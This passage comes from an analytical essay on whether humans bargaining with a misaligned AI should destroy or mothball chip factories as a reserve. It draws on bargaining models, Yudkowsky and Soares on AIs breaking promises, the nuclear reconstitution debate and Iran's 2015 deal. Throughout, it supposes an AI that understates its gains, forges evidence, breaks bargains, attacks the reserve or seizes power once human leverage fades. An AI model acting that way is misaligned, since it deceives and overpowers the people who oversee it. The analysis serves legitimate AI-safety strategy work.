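The right-hand side measures human leverage by adding what the AI would lose without human help to what humans could make it lose in a conflict. Suppose people need 10% of the resources and the AI could produce 95% as much without them. Their help is then worth only 5% to the AI, less than the 10% they need. If they could also inflict losses of *γ* = 8%, the total would be 13% and an acceptable deal might exist. If they then scrapped most of their means of retaliation and *γ* fell to 1%, the total would be 6% and no such deal would be possible.

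Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. Mohseni shows that an AI with enough bargaining power pushes humans down to what they would get if talks failed, or to the minimum that keeps them useful, whichever is higher. Once the AI is fully independent, the condition reduces to *x_h* < *γ*, so humans' only remaining leverage is their ability to hurt the AI. He therefore advises people to preserve that ability. He also advises them to build devices that commit AI to future terms, and to do so while they can still halt the transition to more capable, independent systems, because devices built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

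Mohseni's advice is about as direct a case against destruction as the literature offers. But he isn't writing about mothballed chip factories, which are provocative because humans could restart them unprovoked. His model doesn't include that possibility, since humans in it can hurt the AI only after bargaining fails. Taken literally, the condition would favour any reserve that raised *γ*, however threatening it was to the AI.

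If human leverage shrinks as the AI grows, as Mohseni assumes, a reserve would also be useful only for a limited time. If the AI's output doubled every year, a threat worth 8% of it would be worth 1% after three years. A rival AI might be an exception, because it could threaten everything the first AI owned. That depends on whether ten-year-old chips could still train a serious competitor to an AI that had spent those ten years improving.

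Some people would have more of this leverage than others. Mohseni finds that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut one another and each gets only what it would have without a deal. A small group that alone controls something the AI needs can do well while everyone else does badly. Governments that held separate parts of a reserve might similarly be tempted to make their own deals at the others' expense, and a government that held all of it might protect only its own citizens.

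### When a reserve deters and when it provokes

A small model can include the danger that Mohseni's leaves out. This model is just an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from the published literature.

The AI decides once whether to keep the bargain or attack. *G* is what it gains by breaking the bargain, *c* is what the fighting costs it, and *L* is what it loses if a rival AI gets past it. As before, *q* is the chance of an unprovoked restart and *r* is the chance of a retaliatory one. If the AI keeps the bargain, it expects to lose *qL*. If it attacks, it expects *G* − *c* − *rL*. It therefore attacks if

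*G* − *c* > (*r* − *q*)*L*

Destruction sets *r* and *q* close to zero, so the AI attacks whenever the gain is larger than the cost of fighting. A reserve favours peace only if *r* is larger than *q*, meaning the AI is in more danger from a rival if it attacks than if it doesn't.

Suppose *c* is 0.10 and *L* is 0.50. A contented AI, which already has most of what it wants, would gain only 0.05 by breaking the bargain, while a grasping AI would gain 0.25. The table shows what each can expect under three arrangements.

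| Arrangement | Either AI keeps the bargain | Contented AI attacks | Grasping AI attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction (*r* and *q* near 0) | 0 | −0.05 | +0.15 | Only the grasping AI attacks |
| Protected, trusted reserve (*r* = 0.40, *q* = 0.05) | −0.025 | −0.25 | −0.05 | Neither attacks |
| Exposed, distrusted reserve (*r* = 0.10, *q* = 0.30) | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.10 | Both attack |

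The contented AI attacks the exposed reserve, even though it expects to lose 0.10 in a war, because it expects to lose 0.15 by waiting for humans to betray it. Humans who keep a poorly guarded reserve as insurance could therefore cause a war that neither side wants, and destroying the reserve would prevent it.

Destroying the capacity fails to restrain the grasping AI because only the losses from fighting would then hold it back. The protected reserve restrains it, but narrowly. The chance of retaliation (*r*) has to exceed the chance of betrayal (*q*) by at least 0.30, so the AI would attack if *r* fell from 0.40 to 0.34 or *q* rose from 0.05 to 0.11. An AI that stood to gain more than 0.60 would attack even if humans were certain to retaliate and certain never to cheat.

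The choice between destruction and mothballing often makes no difference to what the AI does. A protected reserve changes the decision only for AIs that would gain between 0.10 and 0.275 from breaking the bargain, since those with less to gain would keep it anyway and those with more would break it anyway. An exposed reserve leads every AI that would gain between 0 and 0.10 to break a bargain it would have kept if humans had destroyed the capacity. Humans would therefore want to know how much the AI stood to gain as well as how good their reserve was, and the AI would have good reason to understate its gain.

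Humans could also try to lower *G* by offering a better deal. After destruction, they could give the grasping AI another 0.15, so that it would gain no more by breaking the bargain than it would lose by fighting. In this example, 0.15 is roughly what humans lose by losing the protected reserve. But once the AI had learned that demands worked, it could make more of them, as the stronger state does in Fearon's model.

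The model leaves out that all five quantities would change over the years, most likely in the AI's favour, and that the two sides would disagree about them. It also leaves out residual capacity, which would keep *r* and *q* somewhat above zero even after destruction. A hidden stock of chips would be a particularly bad compromise, because it can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it, and an AI that found out about it would learn that humans had lied.

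The AI would also have options between peace and total war. It could bomb the warehouse and then offer to resume the bargain, or it could steal the chips. If it expected to capture the reserve, storing the chips would raise *G* as well as *r*. How far humans could raise *r* and lower *q* depends partly on what the AI could inspect and how quickly the equipment would restart.

The model also leaves out how much people would suffer in each case. An attack after humans destroy the capacity might permanently end human self-rule, while an attack on capacity held in reserve might start a war between AIs. Humans might reasonably accept a slightly higher chance of war for a better chance of surviving it.

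### If the rival is misaligned too

Humans who built a rival AI in the middle of a war would be working in a hurry, with damaged equipment, after failing to control the first one. The rival might well be misaligned too. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It page by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a case of this kind, in which a laboratory is negotiating with its AI while a reckless developer is two months away from finishing another. The second AI would wipe out humanity and kill the first AI, so the first has a strong incentive to make a deal.

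The risk that a rival AI would be misaligned makes the reserve much less valuable to humans as a fallback. If a hastily built rival had only a one in five chance of being friendly, it would probably destroy the people it was supposed to rescue. But the first AI has as much to fear from an unfriendly rival as from a friendly one, so *L* stays about the same.

Humans might not really build a rival AI. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that can either trade with people for zinc or steal it. People can punish theft, but doing so also hurts them, so the AI expects punishment only if it would hurt people less than putting up with the theft. By the same reasoning, an AI that took a tenth of humanity's land could assume that nobody would respond by launching a rival that might kill them. The threat is most believable against an AI that is trying to kill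 everyone, since people would then have little left to lose.

This lowers *r* for small violations, but it also lowers *q*. Sensible humans would have little to gain from a surprise restart if they expected the result to kill them. The AI could not rely on that completely, because a faction that was sure its own system would be friendly might still attempt one.

*L* might fall after all if superintelligent AIs can make binding agreements with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that two such AIs could do this, for instance by jointly building a third AI that both trusted and handing power to it in small steps. The first AI might then plan to share the world with a misaligned rival instead of fighting it, in which case humans would have used up their reserve to give the first AI a partner.

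### Keeping the choice open

Humans can still destroy a mothballed factory later, so mothballing postpones a step that they can't reverse. Postponing such a step can be worth a sacrifice when people expect to learn something useful in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans think there is a 70% chance the AI will keep its word. Destroying their capacity gains them 10 if it does and loses them 20 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 1, so it is worth doing. Now suppose they could wait a year and know by the end of it whether the AI was trustworthy, but would lose 2 because the AI would be more suspicious in the meantime. They would then destroy the capacity only if the AI was trustworthy, for an average gain of 5 (70% of 10, minus 2). Waiting is therefore better, even though destroying the capacity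 immediately would also be worthwhile.

That result depends on humans learning something during the year. A treacherous AI could behave perfectly for a year, or for as long as it took to become strong enough to win. If humans knew no more at the end of the year than at the start, they would have given up 2 and gained nothing. During a long peace, humans would probably trust the AI more as it grew stronger, so their trust would be highest when it was most dangerous.

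Waiting can also remove the chance to bargain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) weighs the case for early deals between great powers that don't yet know which of them will dominate. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each cares mainly about the order of magnitude, it values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee it 5,000. But the even split appeals to both sides only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning, because a side that is nearly sure to win has little reason to share equally.

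An AI that was unsure of victory would likewise have a reason to bargain now, and it might not have that reason later. It might not share the risk aversion that makes the deal so attractive to the two countries, and an AI that valued each extra unit equally would gain much less from playing safe. But if the AI was risk-averse, it might no longer need a deal by the time humans found out whether it was trustworthy.

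Forethought suggests ways to limit the damage from deals that people make too early, including time limits, caps on how much anyone can sign away, and clauses that void a badly judged agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Humans could similarly agree to mothball their factories for ten years and then decide whether to scrap them. A clause that voided the bargain could return stored chips to their owners, but it would do little for owners whose chips had been destroyed.

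Forethought acknowledges a drawback of time limits. If one side is stronger when the agreement expires, the new terms will favour it, so both sides may race for a better position as the date approaches. In this bargain, the AI would probably be the stronger side by then. Humans would therefore have a reason to restart their reserve in the ninth year, and the AI would have a reason to attack in the eighth, before they could do so.

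Forethought also considers deals that both sides enforce by retaliating against small violations. These work only if each side can observe the other's strength and cares enough about future cooperation, and if no single violation can be decisive. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because one successful restart or one successful attack on the reserve could settle the contest.

### Would the AI keep its side?

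The calculations so far assume that the AI will keep the bargain for as long as it benefits from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at some point it will stop benefiting, and that nothing else would make the AI keep its promise. They describe a young AI that humans could still shut down, which promises them a share of the future if they let it grow into a superintelligence.

People sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to an accident of evolution. A good reputation was useful to our ancestors, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an instinct to keep promises only when doing so helped them. An AI is made by a different process and would probably keep its word only when it had something to gain. Once it became a superintelligence, nobody could punish it for cheating, so it would no longer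 have a reason to keep its word.

A weaker AI might sincerely mean to keep its promise, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that its more capable successor should count as a different person, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. Even if an AI could bind its future self, humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or a mistake. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't check whether the tools worked.

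Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that such commitments are impossible in principle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate too. Two FairBots cooperate even when their code is different. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI might keep deals with anyone able to recognise a promise-breaker in advance, as a used car dealer might be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else, but humans don't have that ability with an AI.

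Yudkowsky and Soares cite, as a historical parallel, the treaties that European colonists made with Native Americans and broke once the tribes could no longer resist. They add in a footnote that some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and that some of those tribes survive. Their case is weaker against an AI that still has something to fear. They allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, and their practical argument depends on nobody being able to punish the AI, but in the standoff people still can. Destroying the reserve would make them lose that ability sooner. So although Yudkowsky and Soares argue against making any deals with AIs, their argument favours mothballing if humans make one anyway.

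Thompson, an economist, argues that an AI nobody can punish would not necessarily take everything. He compares a superintelligence to a strong ruler with weak subjects. If the ruler seizes the whole harvest this year, his subjects will plant less next year, so a patient enough ruler does better to tax them. Suppose the AI could either steal 10 units of zinc now and only 1 a year afterward, because its victims would produce less, or tax them 4 a year indefinitely. It would choose the tax if it valued next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

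He then removes this protection too, and supposes that the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so if it wants more it has to pay in advance. In another version, several AIs control different areas and people can move between those areas, so each AI has to limit what it takes. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

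The bargain would rule out at least one of these protections, because humans would be promising not to create a rival AI they could turn to instead. Destroying the capacity would probably also remove their means of punishing the AI. They would then depend on the AI's patience and on its wanting something they produce.

Thompson defends that last assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even if it is better at everything. The AI might be a better miner than any human but have more valuable uses for its computing power. Mohseni accepts that such trade can give people some value to the AI, but not that it will be enough, since they must add more value than the land, energy and food they use are worth. He points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

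A patient AI has a reason to keep productive people alive, but it also has a reason to spend resources once on replacing them if machines would permanently produce more on the same land. Thompson's taxpayers discourage theft by working less, which wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't need their work. He briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, though it isn't clear what they could offer an AI that wants nothing from them.

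Even if Thompson's model holds, people may not live well. He notes that slavery easily fits the model, since a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that increased their output. Humans entering the bargain would hope for an agreed share of safety, resources or self-rule, but an AI with the motives Thompson describes would grant self-rule only if it raised production.

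## The nuclear debate over keeping a dormant ability to rearm

Since 1946, nuclear strategists have argued about whether some countries should keep the ability to make new nuclear weapons if every country scrapped its existing ones, a choice much like mothballing. Supporters say that nobody would gain much by cheating if others could soon rearm too. Critics say that a world of half-ready bomb factories would be more dangerous than a world with a few bombs. No one has tried it, so both sides are arguing about a hypothetical world, but theirs is the closest existing argument about whether humans should keep AI-building capacity in reserve.

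### Deterrence without weapons

*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they were in, so the report proposed spreading the plants among the main powers. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no lasting advantage, because its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

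The American journalist Jonathan Schell developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He thought abolition was possible because no treaty can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, a fact often raised as an objection to disarmament. If one country secretly built an arsenal, the countries it threatened would build their own, and the cheat would again face a balance of terror. He called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". His treaty would permit preparations for rearmament but hold them at an agreed level of readiness.

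Michael Mazarr discussed the idea in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited two years later. In the book's version, countries would dismantle their weapons and store the parts so that they could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. Perkovich and Acton, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, describe a slower alternative, a "surge capability" that would take months. They add that even a country that razed its weapons complex would keep a head start as long as its weapons scientists and machinists were alive.

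These proposals suggest that humans have more than two choices. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for AI.

| Nuclear proposal | What the country keeps | Time to rearm | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual arsenal (Mazarr) | Warheads, missiles and guidance sets, stored in pieces | Days or weeks | Chips, model weights and trained staff, kept apart |
| Weaponless deterrence (Schell) | Nuclear material, trained workers and production plants | Weeks | Working data centres and staff, but no trained model |
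| Surge capability | The minimum needed to start again | Months | Mothballed chip factories and a skeleton crew |
| Razed weapons complex | What people remember | At least several months | Residual capacity only |

All the nuclear schemes have similar requirements: other countries must discover cheating early, their reserves must survive long enough to be useful, and they must be able to rebuild about as fast as the cheat. Mazarr thought differences in rebuilding speed were perhaps the most serious problem. As an example, Ford cites three arms control specialists who think Russia could probably make plutonium cores for warheads much faster than the United States, because Russia never stopped remanufacturing them.

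### Schelling's nervous world

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complains that he had not seen any advocate of abolition explain what would happen if a major war broke out. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and within six years the United States had invented, built and used them. Former nuclear powers could rearm far more quickly. Schelling thought that judging whether a country "has the bomb" would require a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when.

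Schelling then works through a crisis in which war looks likely. Each government assumes that the others will start rebuilding their weapons, so it starts too. Some will have hidden nuclear material in preparation, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of Schelling's refrigerator. The first government to get a few weapons could use them on its enemy's bomb factories, threaten to do so unless the enemy let in saboteurs to wreck the factories, or strike at the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Any of these governments could say it was acting in self-defence. Schelling writes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," and he would rather keep the existing "nuclear quiet" between the main powers.

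Perkovich and Acton describe how this race could start by accident. A government might begin to rebuild its arsenal just to show resolve, and a rival might then rush to match it. The same could happen with an AI reserve. Humans might hear a rumour that the AI is planning an attack and open the chip warehouse as a precaution. The AI might see this and attack before the chips are running.

Schelling suggests one possible solution, an emergency agreement under which every side rebuilds a small arsenal while inspectors watch. The AI equivalent is hard to imagine, because a misaligned AI would have to help supervise the construction of its own rival.

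### How much a few weapons can do

Alex Bollfrass of the Stimson Center, a think tank, replied to Schelling in a guest post on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) argues that Schelling overrates what a handful of nuclear weapons can do. He says they can destroy cities, but destroying cities has not won wars. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, yet the fighting ended only when it surrounded the Confederate armies. Bollfrass expects that countries willing to disarm would already have accepted this and agreed on a swift conventional response to any cheating. They would then be less frightened of a rival's first few bombs and would weigh the drawbacks before rushing to build their own.

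This is a reasonable answer to Schelling about nuclear weapons, but most of it doesn't apply to AI. A single rival AI might decide a war even if a few bombs wouldn't, because it could copy itself and keep improving. Conventional force is also of little use against an AI that humans have already failed to remove. Schell saw a similar limit in his own scheme, accepting in *The Power of Abolition* that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

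Bollfrass also assumes that relations between the great powers would improve before they disarmed. Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010) likewise advises waiting until disputes such as those over Taiwan and Kashmir are largely settled. Humans and a misaligned AI, however, would be bargaining while their dispute was still unsettled.

Bollfrass's remaining point is that striking first has drawbacks, which the *q* and *r* model already includes. Mazarr was similarly confident that countries in a race to rearm would not plan to fire each weapon as soon as they had assembled it. Ford doubts that a plan to hold fire would restrain a government that saw a brief chance to stop its enemy from rearming at all. He thinks almost everything depends on whether the enemy's reserve could survive the attack. Acton (2016) also treats stability as conditional, asking when countries would have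 little reason to rearm for fear that an adversary might do so first.

### Surviving a first strike

Schell insisted that no country should be able to destroy another's capacity to rearm with a first strike. Some physicists think deep tunnels could provide most of the protection. Ford replies that the whole chain of rearmament has to survive, along with the roads and communications that connect it. To disable an armed missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to destroy the missile or the submarine, and both are hard. If the warhead is in a bunker and the submarine is in port, the enemy can hit the bunker, the port, the assembly plant or the road between them. Schelling calls such targets "disabling points" and worries that storing weapons in pieces creates more of them.

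An AI reserve could be disabled at many points. Suppose it needs chips, electricity, model weights, trained staff and a working data centre, and that each has an 80% chance of surviving an attack. All five would survive only about 33% of the time. A complete second set elsewhere would raise the chance of having a working set to about 55%. If people could also combine surviving parts from both sites, the chance would be about 82%.

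So making the parts interchangeable would help a great deal, though people would then have to move chips between sites during a war. The figures also assume that each part survives or fails independently, but an AI that found a way to cut the electricity at one site could probably do it at both.

Schell would also have let countries keep missile defences. A country that cheated would then face a large, well-tested defence with only a small, untested arsenal, giving other countries time to rearm. Defending the chip warehouses could likewise raise *r*, the chance of a retaliatory restart. But the same defences would protect a restart that humans began without provocation, which would raise *q* too, and the AI might object to them more than to the chips.

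### A slow restart that the AI can see

A slow restart gives the AI time to notice cheating and complain before it has to fight. If a reserve needed a year to produce a rival, the AI could wait a few weeks for an explanation when someone switched on the power. But if the AI attacked, it would also have that year to find and destroy the reserve. A slow restart therefore lowers both *q* and *r*.

Making the restart visible is more promising. It lowers *q*, because the AI can interrupt a restart it sees, and it may reduce *r* by less, because an AI that has just attacked will expect humans to try a restart anyway. But inspection can show the AI where to strike.

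Schelling recalls that Cold War planners wanted any preparations in a crisis to go unnoticed, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also wanted them to be so visible that the enemy could tell when none were happening. He thinks they agreed, on balance, to keep the need for such preparations to a minimum. Humans could leave an AI reserve designed this way completely alone until after an attack, so any activity at the site would be a clear warning.

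A reserve is hard to leave alone for long because people forget how to use it. In 2000, when the United States began planning to refurbish its W-76 warhead, it found that nobody could still make Fogbank, one of the materials inside. Few records existed, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left or retired. By Ford's account, officials certified a new batch only in 2008, and the scientists reportedly did not know at first what had fixed the problem. Perkovich and Acton see hope in this kind of forgetting. They suggest that once the last generation of weapons workers has died, a former nuclear power would find it as hard as any other country to build a bomb.

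The AI might find that reassuring as well, but humans relying on the reserve would want their engineers to keep practising. Ford warns that rearmament drills could look like actual rearmament, especially in a tense period. Humans could announce the dates years ahead, let the AI watch, and cancel any drill that fell during a dispute. But cancelling drills might leave their crews out of practice when they needed them.

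Harald Müller, another critic of virtual arsenals, expects the institutions that look after a dormant arsenal to resist giving it up. The engineers and guards of an AI reserve might similarly come to see its restart as the purpose of their careers.

### Who holds the keys

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan spread its plants among countries so that the countries could balance one another. Later proposals would have put the remaining weapons under joint control. In 1994, the analyst Roger Speed suggested that nuclear powers eventually hand their last weapons to an international force that would report to the UN Security Council. Perkovich and Acton find this implausible because every country that gave up weapons would want an equal say, and because some countries would fear that the force might use its weapons and others that it never would.

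For an AI reserve, much depends on how many custodians must agree to restart it. Suppose a single government holding the whole reserve has a 10% chance of restarting it without provocation and, after an attack, a 70% chance of surviving and being willing to restart it. Now suppose five such governments each hold one key and decide independently.

| Keys needed | Chance of an unprovoked restart | Chance of a restart after an attack |
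|---|---|---|
| One government holds everything | 10% | 70% |
| Any three of five | About 1% | About 84% |
| All five | About 0.001% | About 17% |

The any-three rule makes an unprovoked restart less likely and a retaliatory one more likely, and almost nothing else in this debate does both. (*q* and *r* would be lower than these figures, because a restart can still fail to produce a rival that gets past the AI.) The AI would most prefer a rule requiring all five keys, since it would then have to stop or bribe only one government to prevent a restart.

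Real governments would not decide independently. A rumour that frightened one would probably frighten its allies, and three of them could plan a restart together. The keys would also achieve little if all the chips were in one country whose army could seize them. The chips would need to be spread across several countries, with too few in each for the host to build a rival alone. Schelling has a related objection to "strategic escrow", a proposal to store warheads away from their missiles under international supervision. He objects that escrow would gather weapons in a few known places after planners had spent decades spreading them out.

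### What counts as a breach

The Brookings chapter proposes a treaty under which countries would dismantle their nuclear weapons but keep the option of rebuilding them. A country that wanted to rearm would have to withdraw from the treaty temporarily, and it would bear the burden of proof. It could put its case to the Security Council and to a contact group of countries with varying political views, which for the United States might include Brazil and India. Neither body could veto its decision to rearm.

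The grounds for withdrawal are broad and include a suspected nuclear programme that inspectors can't confirm or rule out, work on advanced biological weapons, and a very threatening build-up of conventional forces. Brookings defends this breadth by arguing that a country in serious danger would break a stricter treaty anyway.

A misaligned AI could hardly accept a rule that let humans restart on suspicion alone. Humans can't read its intentions, so they would always have some reason to suspect it and could restart whenever they liked. Requiring them to prove a breach first would lower *q*. It would lower *r* only slightly in the case of an open attack, which would be easy to prove. Small or deniable breaches are harder, because the AI might be able to forge evidence of its innocence and a faction that wanted a rival might forge evidence of its guilt.

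Those who judge whether a breach has occurred may also prefer not to find one. Ford cites David Kay, a former weapons inspector, who argued that governments avoid discovering violations when the discovery would force them to act. Kay's example is the Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. A panel that also feared the rival AI would have a strong motive to explain away almost anything short of an attack.

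### An opponent that never disarmed

In the nuclear schemes, every country starts with no weapons. A cheat has to build them, and its rivals can use that time to build their own. The misaligned AI already exists and would have nothing to rebuild, like a country that kept its arsenal when its rival kept only a weapons factory. The strategist Herman Kahn thought a disarmed world would be "hopelessly unstable" without a reliable answer to hidden weapons, and in this case one side has its weapons in the open.

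This changes Schelling's race, because the AI has no reason to hurry its own rearmament and so would not need to match every human preparation. But it would have an even stronger reason to strike first, because it could use what it already had against a side with nothing ready. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected to Schell that only weapons can deter, not the factories that produce them. His objection is more convincing when the other side already has weapons.

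Only humans would hold a reserve, so there would be no second reserve to match to it in restart speed. The AI might restore some of the balance by also putting part of its computing power into storage. Each side could then restart its reserve if the other cheated, although the AI would still be running on the rest of its computing power.

Speed is probably the biggest difference between the nuclear and AI cases. The countries Mazarr describes could reassemble weapons in days or weeks. Humans might need months to train a rival AI even with the chips in place, and the misaligned AI could act within hours. Waltz raised the Cold War problem of the "Hamburg grab", in which an attacker quickly takes one city and then relies on its victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war over it. Similarly, an AI could take over a few power stations in an afternoon and offer to leave everything else alone, and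 few people would release a dangerous rival AI in response.

The ability to build a nuclear weapon may have given some countries influence. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to gain leverage this way, because everyone knows they could build a bomb quickly and few observers think they are doing so. Fuhrmann adds that the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable, as they would be for humans facing extinction. Ford's best example is Japan in 2006, when the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo after North Korea's first nuclear test to reassure the Japanese government that it didn't need a bomb. But Japan was influencing an ally, which is much easier than stopping an enemy, and that ally already had thousands of nuclear weapons.

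The United States has also used its ability to build more weapons as a reason to store fewer, but it has always kept some deployed. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute as *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons*, Ford calls this approach very promising and a world of disarmed states poised to rearm "much more problematic". Humans with only a mothballed reserve would be in a similar position to those disarmed states. They would be safer if they could also hurt the AI in the first hours of an attack, for instance by cutting power to the data centres it runs on.

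## Historical cases of destroyed, stored and surrendered weapons capacity

Nobody has tried weaponless deterrence, but several governments and one guerrilla army have given up weapons, or the means of making them, to satisfy an opponent. The side that disarmed corresponds roughly to humans in the bargain, and the opponent to the misaligned AI. Iran is the most useful case because it stored some of its equipment and wrecked other equipment under the same agreement.

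### What Iran stored and what it wrecked

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Before the relief began, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had to confirm that Iran had done what it promised. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) lists what the inspectors had confirmed by 16 January 2016.

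Iran had put most of its centrifuges into storage. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Natanz, the main enrichment plant, had held more than 16,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. Iran left 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest model in place there and moved the rest, with their pipework, to another hall under continuous monitoring. The stored machines included every IR-2m, a more advanced type. At Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain, Iran left 1,044 centrifuges in place but removed all the uranium.

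Iran went further with the unfinished reactor at Arak. It removed the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel, and poured concrete into its openings until the IAEA was satisfied that nobody could use it again. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), there had been concerns that the reactor, as first designed, could produce 8 to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. Iran also wrecked one group of test centrifuges at Natanz by pulling out the rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

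In a follow-up report under the same title that May, the IAEA noted that Iran had taken two rotors out of the storage hall, under monitoring, to test them for making harmless isotopes. The agency put the cost of its extra work in Iran at €9.2 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a chip factory.

The other powers accepted the IAEA's findings and lifted sanctions, but some outsiders still had doubts. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Implementation Day Report* pointed out that inspectors had counted and numbered the rotor tubes Iran showed them but could not tell whether Iran had shown them all. The institute, a research group in Washington, also estimated that Iran would need 7 to 13 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. The lower figure was based on Iran reinstalling its stored IR-2m centrifuges. A country worried that Iran might suddenly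 try to build a bomb therefore had to consider the stored centrifuges as well as those still running.

### How quickly each came back

The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018. President Trump called it a "horrible one-sided deal" and complained that it ignored other issues, such as ballistic missiles. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran kept to the main nuclear limits for more than a year afterwards. The stronger side broke the bargain while the weaker side was keeping it, and complained largely about issues the bargain had never covered. An AI might likewise decide it wanted something else, even if it was fully satisfied with the state of the chip factories.

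Iran gradually began to exceed the limits in July 2019. That November it announced that it would resume enriching uranium at Fordow, and the centrifuges it had left there were doing so within a week. By late 2020, IR-2m centrifuges were enriching uranium at Natanz. By April 2021, Iran was enriching to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that a bomb needs. The agreement's limit was 3.67%.

Iran also went beyond the centrifuges it had stored. By early 2022, it had installed 189 IR-6 centrifuges, a still more advanced model, at Fordow. The Arms Control Association (2022) thought Iran could dismantle and store its new machines again fairly easily, but that nothing could undo what it had learned from running them. By June 2025, Iran had almost 22,000 centrifuges installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards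 Reports* (2025).

Iran's Arak reactor had never run when workers filled its vessel with concrete, and more than nine years later Iran still had no working reactor there. A working group led by China and the United States helped to redesign it after 2016. In March 2021 Iran began testing the fluid and cooling circuits without fuel, but the planned start slipped from 2023 to 2026.

Comparing the week for the storable equipment with the more than nine years for the ruined equipment is unfair in several ways. Iran was building a different reactor, one that would produce less than a kilogram of plutonium a year, and it didn't try to restore the old one as fast as it could. The original reactor had also never run. The centrifuges that restarted within a week had stayed bolted in place, while those in the storage hall took longer to return. And a centrifuge plant is made of thousands of identical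 small machines, so Iran could restart part of it at a time, which isn't possible with a reactor.

Stored chips are like Iran's centrifuges, because a data centre can run with some of its chips missing. A chip factory is more like the reactor, since one missing machine can stop the whole production line. Iran's record suggests that humans could quickly restore AI-building capacity if the chips were only stored, but would take years to recover if a few critical factory tools were wrecked. The record isn't enough to estimate either recovery time reliably.

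### The spare tubes

In January 2019, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, complicated the comparison further when he said on state television that Iran had secretly bought replacements for the tubes in the calandria before filling the originals with concrete. According to Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor*, he claimed that only he and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had known. He said Iran had expected the West to break its word, so instead of destroying the bridges behind it, "we even made new bridges". Schelling's army burns its bridge in full view of the enemy, whereas by Salehi's account Iran disabled the original tubes in front of inspectors while hiding the replacements.

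There is no sign that Iran's spare tubes sped anything up, since the redesign went ahead with a new core. But their purchase made the concession less final than it looked, even though the IAEA had certified it truthfully. Inspectors could confirm that the old vessel was ruined, but not that Iran had no spare parts.

Salehi said this to answer Iranian hardliners who accused the government of pouring concrete into the reactor's core, not to threaten anyone. Leaders who give up AI-building capacity would face similar critics, and they too would be tempted to reassure citizens by hinting that they had kept something back. Because the AI would hear those hints as well, a government might have to choose between looking weak at home and looking dishonest to the AI, even if it had hidden nothing.

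### The bombing and what followed

Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025. According to the institute, the attacks destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. Israel also hit the unfinished Arak reactor, even though Iran had wrecked the original core and accepted a much less dangerous design for its replacement. Cyprus Mail's *Israeli strikes hit Iranian reactor being built, nearby plant, IAEA says* (2025) notes that Iran had told the IAEA it would start the reactor in 2026. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the strike targeted the roof and the core seal to prevent Iran from restoring the reactor.

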